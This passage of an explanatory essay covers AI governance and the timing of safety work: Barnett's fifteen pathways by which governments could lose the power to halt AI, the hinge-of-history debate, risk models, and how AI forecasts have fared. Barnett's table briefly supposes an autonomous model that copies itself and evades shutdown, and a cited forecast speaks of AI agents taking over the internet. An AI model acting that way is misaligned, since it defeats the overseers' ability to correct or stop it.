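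But the winner must keep the promise after becoming strong enough to break it. An early agreement achieves nothing without a means of enforcement that survives the race, and nobody has yet shown how to build one. Still, the opportunity to bargain will disappear once the winner is known, however fast AI improves.

Sometimes people can postpone the decision itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so people can use advice from superintelligent AI to work out who should own the stars before anyone claims them.

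### How governments could lose the power to restrain AI

The most detailed account of a closing window is Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), which concerns the spread of chips, methods and models. Barnett works at MIRI, the former Singularity Institute. His question is narrower than Emerson's. He asks whether major governments could still stop further AI development if they came to believe it was unacceptably dangerous.

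In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favoured building an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI, and eventually using it. One can accept Barnett's account of how governments might lose this ability without agreeing that they should use it. But his interest in a halt affects which kind of leverage he measures. He acknowledges that a government that planned to rely on lawsuits and company safety reports would lose much less from the developments he describes.

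He assumes a system of restraint in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. They would also move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that makes the ban easier to evade. Each state would let the others check that it was complying. People could keep using existing models, because he assumes these are not yet catastrophically dangerous.

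The system focuses on training because training is easy to notice. It may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. He considers a model dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build another model that could, or be modified to do either.

He then describes 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint, and grades how hard each would be to reverse.

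| Group | Pathway | What goes wrong | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips become untraceable | Smugglers and uncooperative states hold too many | Difficult |
| Hardware | New chips become untraceable | More factories and countries learn to make them | Difficult |
| Hardware | Operators defeat the monitoring | States stop trusting the devices that check how others use chips | Reversible |
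| Training limits | Distributed training | Developers train one model across many small, unmonitored sites | Difficult |
| Training limits | Continued algorithmic progress | A dangerous model takes less and less computing power | Almost impossible |
| Training limits | New methods, or running models for longer | Models become dangerous without a large training run | Almost impossible |
| Training limits | Research restrictions fail | Researchers move abroad or join secret programmes | Difficult |
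| Dangerous models | Someone develops one | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone releases or steals one | People can run it on a few chips of their own | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | An autonomous one gets out | It copies itself and evades attempts to shut it down | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Dependence and public support | The economy and the voters come to rely on AI | Difficult |
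| Politics | Company influence | Rich companies lobby and campaign against restraint | Reversible |
| Politics | States refuse inspection | Rivals can't confirm that others are complying | Reversible |
| Politics | Weak enforcement | Violators expect no consequences | Reversible |
| Politics | Geopolitical change | War or a wider spread of power prevents agreement | Difficult |

Five of the pathways are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult to reverse and four are reversible. Three of the four reversible ones are political, although politics is what stops governments from restraining AI today. Persuasion can't undo gains in algorithmic efficiency, but Barnett is hopeful because leaders can change their minds. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

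Algorithmic progress is the easiest pathway to put into numbers. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is g, a hundredfold fall takes

t = ln(100) / ln(g)

years, which is about 4.2 years at 3 times a year and 1.1 years at 60. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and that inspectors can find any group of more than 100. Then the inspectors have about four years on the low estimate and about thirteen months on the high one before somebody could train the model out of sight. Another hundredfold fall would bring it down to a single chip, after 8.4 years in total or about 2.2.

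Governments could slow progress by restricting research, but findings that had already been published would remain known. The range of estimates for how much time is left is also too wide to plan around. A treaty that took three years to negotiate would be in time if the longest estimate were right, but far too late if the shortest were.

The pathways also make one another worse. A hidden stock of chips matters more after a few years of better algorithms, because the same chips may then be enough to train a dangerous system. If AI systems can do AI research, governments can no longer restrain that research by monitoring a small number of human experts. The evidence on AI doing AI research therefore matters to Barnett's argument even if it never leads to an intelligence explosion.

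Most AI computing power now sits in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. Barnett thinks governments could therefore still restrain AI development. In his view, this option is weakening as companies sell chips more widely, smugglers move others, and researchers publish ways to train models across scattered sites. The measures he recommends, which would not themselves halt development, include tracking chips, keeping chip production in few hands, developing monitoring devices, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to China.

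Barnett's grades are judgements without probabilities or dates, and they apply only to the system he describes. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, with better defences against misuse, than try to keep the technology in few hands. If that works, governments could lose every option in Barnett's table and still have plenty of influence over the outcome. Barnett and Scher doubt this would work, because some weapons, especially biological ones, appear much easier to use than to defend against. The disagreement therefore depends on how well countries can detect and contain an engineered disease.

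### A point of no return that nobody can see

Barnett admits that his pathways have no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a system can build a dangerous successor on its own. Before training a model, developers don't know exactly what it will be able to do. People may learn where the threshold was only after crossing it, so he advises governments to act early.

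Nobody could check Emerson's claim, because he didn't say what event would close the window. Barnett's claim may seem just as hard to refute, because its threshold is invisible.

But researchers can look for evidence that the threshold is getting closer even if they don't know exactly where it is. They can estimate how many chips are outside known data centres, how much computing power it takes to match last year's best model, and whether training across scattered sites works as well as training in one place. If those numbers stayed level for five years, Barnett's claim that the window is closing would look much weaker. The claim would be easier to test if he had said in advance which values would show that restraint was no longer possible.

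Invisibility does give some support to caution, but how much depends on the price. Let p be the chance of passing the point of no return in the coming year, V the value of keeping the option to restrain AI, and c the cost of a year's precautions. If those precautions would work, they are worth taking when

p × V > c

If the option is worth 1,000 times the burden of tracking chips for a year, a 0.1 per cent chance of losing it is enough to justify the tracking. If it is worth only ten times the burden of a year without new models, the chance must be above 10 per cent to justify a halt. Not knowing where the threshold lies is no reason to think the chance is high, so this uncertainty justifies less burdensome measures much more easily than a halt. Barnett mostly recommends less burdensome measures.

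There may also be more than one unseen threshold. Barnett wants the chip supply chain to stay concentrated and the chips to sit in a few monitored data centres, because both make it easier to stop dangerous training. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and access to the best AI kept open to many parties, because they fear that a small group could take power and keep it. Barnett would let people use the chips remotely, which keeps access broad, but whoever runs the data centres could cut it off. A government that acted early to avoid losing control of AI could therefore make it easier for someone to gain lasting power. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad lock-in under their own favoured plan as medium, and the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low.

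## Whether acting now achieves more than acting later

Someone can accept that the window will close and still doubt that now is the best time to act. People in ten or a hundred years may have better opportunities, and they will almost certainly know more. Philosophers have mostly compared the present era with all others, but anyone with money or working years to spend on AI safety faces a narrower choice, between this year and a later one that may still come before the window closes.

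### Parfit, Ord and the hinge of history

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." That sentence gave its name to the hinge of history hypothesis, the idea that people living now have more influence over the long-run future than people at other times.

Parfit gave only brief reasons, which MacAskill has collected. He argued that technology had changed the world faster in the last two centuries than ever before, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves as well as their surroundings. If they survived this dangerous period, their descendants could spread across the galaxy, where a single disaster would be much less likely to kill everyone. In a 2015 talk, Parfit added that the observable universe fairly likely contained no other intelligent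 life. Humanity might then be the only possible source of a civilisation lasting billions of years, and he warned that we could end that possibility.

Toby Ord made the case at length in *The Precipice* (2020). According to Mogensen, he relies mainly on a comparison with the past, arguing that since the invention of nuclear weapons, humans have for the first time posed a greater danger to their own survival than nature does. Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and he attributes almost two-thirds of that risk to misaligned superintelligence. In a Times Higher Education interview, *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020), he compared humanity to an adolescent who has yet to reach maturity.

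Both philosophers were thinking in centuries. If the hinge lasts 300 years, people may lose little by spending the first ten learning what to do. Ord's figures give more support to the claim that time to shape AI is limited, because he attributes most of the danger to AI, which could arrive early in the century.

### The odds against any one time

MacAskill tests a strong version of the hypothesis, in which civilisation goes on to settle the stars and people alive today are among the very most influential who will ever live.

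MacAskill starts with what to believe before looking at any evidence. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a given Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest. He treats influence the same way. If people settled just 0.1 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way, with as many people at each as there are on Earth, a trillion trillion people would be yet to come. A given person's chance of being among the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

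MacAskill's next premise is that the evidence isn't strong enough to overcome the low starting chance. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, that chance is one in 100 million. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. For comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The arguments about superintelligence are informal, and few outsiders had examined them closely when he wrote.

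He also thinks a mistake in the reasoning is the more likely explanation. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most important moment ever should suspect their own judgement, because present events are easier to notice than past or future ones. In the third century BC, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival states at once, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was partly right. Qin did unify China, and although its dynasty fell after about fifteen years, later rulers kept returning to the idea of a single empire for two thousand years.

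### The dispute over the starting odds

Mogensen replies that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit meant a time when humanity's survival is in doubt. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive for a very long time, and if we knew that, nobody would need to hurry to prevent extinction.

One could repair the definition by requiring only that the *expected* number of future people is enormous, but that changes the calculation. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, the starting chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. For example, if you join a queue that is equally likely to contain one person or 999, and you are equally likely to be in any place in it, its average length is 500. Your chance of being at the front is still just over 50 per cent,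 because half the time you are the only person in it.

Mogensen supposes a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude larger than one in a million trillion.

One in 77,000 is still small, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence with a factor of more than 8,000. But it is small largely because MacAskill asks about only a million people. If we ask instead whether today's whole population has more influence than anyone still to come, the starting chance is at least 10 per cent on Mogensen's assumption, because nobody follows the last generation. (Being last gives people no leverage if they can't prevent the end, as with the comet that no rocket can move.)

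Ord objected to a different step when MacAskill first published the argument as a blog post. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, so he thought a century should be less likely to be decisive the further ahead it lies. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that hasn't happened in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives this century a chance of about one in 2,000. Ord preferred to count lives instead of years. Roughly a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent on the variant of the rule he favoured.

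MacAskill answers that the result depends heavily on where one starts counting, such as from the first humans, the first farms or the first computers. The rule would also have implied that the most influential people were very likely in the past, and nobody would use it to identify the funniest person ever. These are fair objections to using the rule for every kind of record, but weaker objections to using it for an event that can happen only once. However, such an event could still occur in a century when people have no power over it.

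Neither man can prove that his starting point is right, and that uncertainty weakens MacAskill's argument. Someone who gives Ord's 2.5 per cent only a one-in-ten chance of being right already starts at about one in 400. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 would then raise the probability to about 20 per cent. The argument from long odds works only for someone almost certain that all future people should count equally.

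A window claim about AI also needs much less than the full hypothesis. MacAskill considers a version that compares people today only with those of the next thousand years, because nobody can reliably pass resources on much further. If all hundred decades start out equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a 1 per cent chance. Evidence that is 99 times as likely if this decade is the most influential as if it is not would raise that chance to 50 per cent. MacAskill thinks it is easier to argue that people in the next few centuries will have more influence than those in the distant future, and harder to argue that people today have more influence than those in the next few centuries. Many of the arguments about AI make the harder claim, so they have to support it themselves.

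### Whether later people will be more influential

MacAskill's other argument is that people's influence has grown over time, mainly because their knowledge has, and will probably keep growing. This argument doesn't depend on starting odds.

He compares people today with an educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. Such a person knew of almost none of the dangers to human survival and could have done nothing about them. Their moral views would have been an even bigger problem, because they thought slavery was natural and torture acceptable, and would have spent their money accordingly. People in 1970 were closer to us, but they didn't know about nuclear winter, which scientists worked out only in the 1980s, or how successful deep learning would be, which researchers learned only in the 2010s. If people in 2100 know that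 much more than we do, we should let them decide how to spend our resources.

MacAskill concedes that the present is unusual in at least two ways. Humanity still lives on one planet, so a person can reach almost everyone else at once, and any given sum is a relatively large share of total resources. The world economy is also growing at a rate it can't sustain. Even 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth means rapid invention, which makes people more likely to discover whatever technology determines the future. But he thinks that both facts might apply equally to the next few centuries, and that fast change makes long plans harder to carry out.

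Mogensen doubts that MacAskill has separated spending from investing clearly enough to support this argument. People in the past achieved much of what they could by shaping the people who came after them. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investing but seems to count spreading a religion's values as spending, and it is hard to see why the two should be classified differently.

Mogensen adds that even if spending achieves more over time, that isn't enough to justify saving. Suppose a pound did one unit of good in 1600 and does ten today, whether it is spent directly or invested. Spending has become ten times as effective, but investing is still no better than spending. The choice depends on the gap between how much good each does at a given time, and MacAskill doesn't compare these gaps.

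Someone who claims that time is limited is predicting that the historical trend will break, so they can accept the whole trend up to now. Knowledge might keep growing after the window closes while the ability to use it disappears. By 2025, MacAskill himself was arguing that some decisions about AI can't wait for better-informed successors.

### When high risk makes the present important

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction can be a reason to value long-term safety work less, even though such a risk seems to make the present unusually important.

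His simplest model, adapted from Ord, assumes that each century of human life has the same value, v, and that each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future after this century is then

v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries of human life, because humanity probably won't last long. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the expected value is 999 centuries.

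Now suppose that people can halve the risk for this century but can't affect later ones. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, this adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, but survivors can expect a fairly short future. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, it adds only 0.05 points, but the expected future is much longer. The two effects cancel exactly, so in both cases halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, which is valuable but not astronomically so.

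The result changes if the danger is temporary, as in Carl Sagan's "time of perils". Thorstad assumes a 20 per cent risk in each dangerous century and a much lower risk afterwards. The table gives his figures, in centuries of human life, for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
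| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The work is enormously valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 per cent daily chance of dying for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first person should do everything possible to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time.

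Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall unconvincing. Ord hopes humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. But several countries already contain more than 5 per cent of the world's people, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than that could explain. The economic researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that societies will spend more on safety as they grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad replies that new technology causes most of the danger, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine for deflecting asteroids, for example, could also steer one towards the Earth.

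In a footnote, however, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, which many people who make window claims about AI expect. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent later catastrophes, the dangerous period might last decades and the later risk might be tiny, which would put the work near the top right of the table. Anyone who relies on this has to defend both the prediction that AI is dangerous now and the prediction that it will later keep people safe for a very long time.

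Someone who cares mainly about people already alive needs only the first prediction. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk from 20 to 18 per cent saves 160 million lives on average, however dangerous later centuries are. Thorstad doesn't deny this. "We cannot entirely diminish the importance of taking existential threats seriously", he says in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023).

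### The Collingridge dilemma

Within an era, too, people have to choose between acting early, when they know little, and acting late, when they have little control. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

One of his examples is the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Officials could see the dust and act on it, but they could not have predicted the larger social effects of cars confidently enough to justify controls. By the time those effects were plain, people had built towns, jobs and habits around driving.

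Collingridge also discussed lead in petrol. Refiners added it to make fuel burn more smoothly, and manufacturers then designed engines that depended on it. Removing the lead later meant changing both the refineries and the engines.

Collingridge thought that people would often fail to get better predictions, and advised decision-makers to prefer choices that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong. A government that knows little about future AI might therefore start with a register of large data centres, which it could quickly abolish, and leave detailed rules about how to build models until later. The advice is less useful where people might be unable to recover from the first serious mistake, which is Bostrom's reason for treating existential risks differently.

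In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which is still hot enough to shape but may cool and set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review on the blog Crooked Timber, calls three claims contentious: that society is now relatively plastic, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to go from early plasticity to later rigidity. Even if all three are true, people may not know what future to aim for, whereas a glassblower knows what a good vase looks like. For example, the officials who worried about dust had plenty of control over the car but used it on the wrong problem.

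### Which work to do early

Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* starts with what he calls nearsightedness, the greater difficulty of understanding a danger the further away it is. Suppose a researcher spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may later find that another risk was more serious, that she had studied the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI research would have solved it anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Someone who starts later is less likely to waste ten years of work in these ways.

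Ord gives four reasons why other work is worth more when people do it early:

- **Setting a course.** If a movement is training the wrong specialists, every year before it notices adds to the waste.
- **Self-improvement.** A student who gets a degree at 22 can use it for longer than one who gets it at 50, and an organisation that becomes more efficient benefits in the same way.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of later work, since the recruits will recruit others, until most of the people who are easy to interest have joined.
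- **Serial depth.** Builders can't start the second storey of a skyscraper before the first, however many of them there are, and some research also has to go in order.

He was least sure of the last, because the business examples he knew of needed a head start of only a couple of years.

He guessed that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. If both guesses were right, and the two kinds of work would have been equally useful later, a year of work on growth or direction in 2014 was worth more than a hundred years of specific research. But he was relying on surveys in which experts gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 or 2050, and he advised people to move towards specific research as the date approached. Someone who now expects human-level AI within a few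 years can accept his whole argument and conclude that the time for recruiting students has largely passed.

Ord also accepted that some early research could be worth doing for its indirect effects. It might show whether the danger was real, or make the subject respectable enough for academics to join. It might also help the movement keep its members, which would be hard if it produced only abstract arguments for decades.

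Bostrom reached similar conclusions that year in "Crunch time", the last chapter of *Superintelligence*. He pointed out that a discoverer usually gives the world something sooner than it would otherwise have had it. If a mathematician proves a theorem ten years before anyone else would have, the world has the theorem ten years sooner. For many deep questions in mathematics and philosophy, those years make little difference, and Bostrom suggested leaving some of these questions to more capable successors, perhaps including superintelligent machines.

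He argued that people should work now on problems that they must solve before an intelligence explosion and where extra effort is likely to help. He also favoured work that looks good under many assumptions, because some research that seems helpful could make matters worse, for example by speeding up AI before anyone can control it. Above all, he recommended strategic analysis, meaning the search for considerations that could change the whole direction of the effort, and building a group of capable people and donors who would take the subject seriously. He added technical work on controlling AI and better practices among AI researchers as more specific aims.

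Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb without knowing when it will go off. Because nobody can tell when advanced AI will arrive, it is hard to save direct work for the period just before it does.

### Working for the less likely early date

Ord's advice assumes that people have about as much time as they expect. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked what people should do if AI might come much sooner than they expect, even though it probably won't.

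He compared the possibility that roughly human-level AI would arrive within 20 years with the possibility that it would take between 20 and 70 years. Most people thought the later period much more likely, which seemed a reason to focus on it. But many people would have time to prepare for a later arrival, while only those already at work could do much about an early one. Each of them would therefore contribute a larger share of the total work if AI came soon.

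Their share matters because extra work has diminishing returns. When researchers have little idea how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to their chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If S is the early problem and L the later one, the value of a little extra work on S compared with L is

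v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is all the work it will eventually receive. He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which gives 3.3. Work for the less likely early date would be about three times as valuable.

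In his other model, work attracts more work, so raising the total by 1 per cent today keeps it 1 per cent higher from then on. People can therefore help with the later problem by starting a field now that will have grown by the time they need it. The choice between problems in this model depends on how much work each has already received.

The median estimate was that people had already done three times as much work on the later problem as on the early one, so a newcomer would add proportionally less to it. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one.

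Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The individual estimates varied so widely that the first model gives 0.12 when the lowest ones are combined and 153 when the highest are. The figures still support his more modest conclusion that neither kind of work was obviously thousands of times better than the other, so it made sense for some people to do each.

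He suspected that too few people were working on the possibility that advanced AI would arrive early, because people hate to look silly. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1 per cent chance of happening will most likely look foolish at the end, even if they were right to prepare.

A later paper, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, models a single funder who controls all the money and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence. Real funders control only part of the money and have to guess what the others will do. If everyone else is saving their money for the last few years before AGI, a small funder may do best to spend now, even if a funder who controlled all the money would save it.

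### How much waiting has to gain

Suppose that effort will be three times as effective if people wait, but that there is a probability q that the window closes first and the effort achieves nothing. Waiting is better only if

3 × (1 − q) > 1

which means that q must be below two-thirds. In general, if waiting multiplies the effectiveness of the effort by k, q must be below 1 − 1/k.

| What waiting does | k | Waiting is better if q is below |
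|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance of choosing well from 60 to 80 per cent | 1.33 | 25% |
| Triples effectiveness | 3 | 67% |
| Improves specific research tenfold, as Ord guessed in 2014 | 10 | 90% |
| Reduces the value of recruiting to a tenth | 0.1 | Never |

If the tripling takes ten years, waiting is better as long as the chance that the window closes is below about 10 per cent a year. That limit rises to about 42 per cent a year if the tripling takes two years. The window may also close only partly. If effort after the closing event would still have a fifth of its usual effect, waiting for a tripling is better as long as q is below 83 per cent.

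Diminishing returns make it sensible to divide effort between now and later, even though these thresholds suggest an all-or-nothing choice. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption that each doubling of effort helps equally, and if nobody else is working on the problem, the best share to spend now in the threefold example is 1.5 times the chance that the window closes first. If that chance is 10 per cent, people should spend 15 per cent of their effort now. If it is 30 per cent, they should spend 45 per cent now, even though 30 per cent is well below the two-thirds at which acting now becomes better for a single, indivisible effort.

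### How early work turned out

The work people did between 2000 and 2015 offers a rough test of Ord's advice. Most people who have assessed that work took part in it or funded it, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Early designs for safe AI are now outdated. *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's first detailed attempt at the problem, tried to specify a safe machine before anyone knew that neural networks trained on huge amounts of data would succeed. He later told visitors to his website to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier, including that work, as written by a different person with the same name.

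MIRI's mathematical research had a mixed reception. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after its technical advisers reviewed the research. It had strong reservations about the work but credited MIRI with drawing attention to the alignment problem early. A year later it made a much larger grant, partly because a new paper on how a reasoner should handle uncertainty about mathematics had impressed an outside expert. But at the start of 2024 MIRI put public communication and policy ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

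Some of the concepts outlasted the designs. In 2015 MIRI researchers and a colleague published a paper on "corrigibility", meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They didn't find a satisfactory way to build it in, but researchers still use the term and now study the problem in real systems.

One of the most widely used techniques has roots outside the safety movement. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. Companies later used the same basic method to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive. The researchers said they were following the approach of machine-learning papers from 2012 and 2014 about teaching robots and other agents. Their lead author, Paul Christiano, had earlier worked with MIRI on mathematical logic, so the early safety work may have contributed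 more by interesting him in the problem than by giving him the method.

Recruitment and persuasion had the clearest effects. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute and declined to recommend it to donors. By 2016 he had written publicly that he had changed his mind about the risks of AI, and Open Philanthropy, which he led, became one of the largest funders of work to reduce them.

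The same persuasion also helped people who wanted to build AI. Hassabis and Legg met Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and he became an early investor in DeepMind. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but this kind of growth doesn't fit Ord's scheme well. Ord assumed that early recruits would add to later work on safety, but some of them shortened the time available for it.

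## How the stated dates have fared

Anyone deciding whether to work on AI safety now or later needs some idea of how much time there is. People have predicted dates for advanced AI since 1950, and many of those dates have passed. How much a missed date matters depends on what the speaker predicted.

Some dates are forecasts of when somebody will build a certain kind of AI, and others are deadlines for people to act. Many warnings, including Emerson's, have no date. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that "we are on the cusp of irreversible change". He may be right, but because he gave no date, no event in a particular year could show that he was wrong.

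A forecast of when some kind of AI will arrive is fairly easy to check if the forecaster defined that AI well enough. It is easy to see whether people acted by a deadline, but much harder to tell whether the deadline was real, because somebody would have to try to shape AI after it had passed and find that they were too late.

### The dated claims

| Speaker | Year | Kind | Claim | Implied date | Result by December 2026 |
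|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | Forecast | In five-minute chats, computers will fool an average questioner at least 30 per cent of the time | 2000 | Missed, but true by 2025 at the latest |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | Forecast | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" "within the twentieth century" | End of 2000 | Missed |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Forecast | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | 2005 to 2030 | Right about 2005, otherwise open |
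| Ray Kurzweil | 2002 | Forecast | A computer will pass a strict Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Forecast | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Ben Goertzel | 2006 | Forecast with a condition | "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", if people really try | 2016 | Missed |
| Peter Voss | 2007 | Forecast | AIs "almost certainly in less than 10 years" | 2017 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | Forecast | AI will write up to 90 per cent of software code | Late 2025 | Partly right |
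| António Guterres | 2025 | Deadline | A binding ban on autonomous lethal weapons | 2026 | Missed |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | 2025 | Deadline | Governments agree on red lines "by the end of 2026" | 31 December 2026 | No agreement |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | Forecast | AI that builds its successor by itself "may be only 1–2 years away" | January 2027 to January 2028 | Open |
| Amodei | September 2026 | Forecast | A swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" | March to September 2027 | Open |
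| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | Deadline | Congress has "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" | About September 2027 | Open |
| António Guterres | November 2026 | Deadline | A global framework for managing AI risks | November 2027 | Open |

Some of the misses are worse than others. Good gave odds only a little better than even, and well-calibrated forecasts at such odds are still wrong nearly half the time. What Turing predicted did happen, but later than he said it would. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The participants took the program for the human 73 per cent of the time.

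Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is still open because he accepted a harder test. Under his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, three judges interview each candidate for two hours.

If Goertzel never got the effort he asked for, the missed date doesn't show whether his plan would have worked.

Vinge gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this kind of claim for thirty years, and people can repeat a forecast like "thirty years from now" unchanged every year. His other forecast, that people would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, reached its deadline in 2023. It is hard to judge, because the computers of 2023 may have been powerful enough to run such an intelligence even though nobody knew how to write the program.

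Amodei's forecast about code came closest to being right on time. According to Fortune (2026), it largely came true at Anthropic. That is generous, since Anthropic's own figure for May 2026, some months after the forecast date, was only "over 80 per cent", and Amodei had been talking about software in general. The words "up to" also make such a forecast hard to prove wrong. Still, anyone who had ignored it because Good's and Goertzel's forecasts had failed would have been badly surprised.

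### Ninety-five predictions

Famous predictions may not be typical. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined a much larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median of a group of experts' opinions. He did not adjust the dates of forecasters who had in mind a machine somewhat better or worse than a human.

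The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. According to an old joke, AI is always about twenty years away, soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too late for him to be proved wrong during his career. The data gave this some support, since 34 of the 95 predictions (36 per cent) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, and the 15 that had already failed followed much the same pattern. But most predictions fell outside that range, and Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering among experts weak evidence.

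They found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts did no better than anyone else, since 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts had chosen 16 to 25 years. This comparison was mistaken because, as Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or an argument. Good, Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks therefore each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction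 and said that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then counted again, with the forecasters sorted by occupation:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

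The groups differed, although Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers were the most optimistic, but this may be because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make a career of it, rather than because they knew more.

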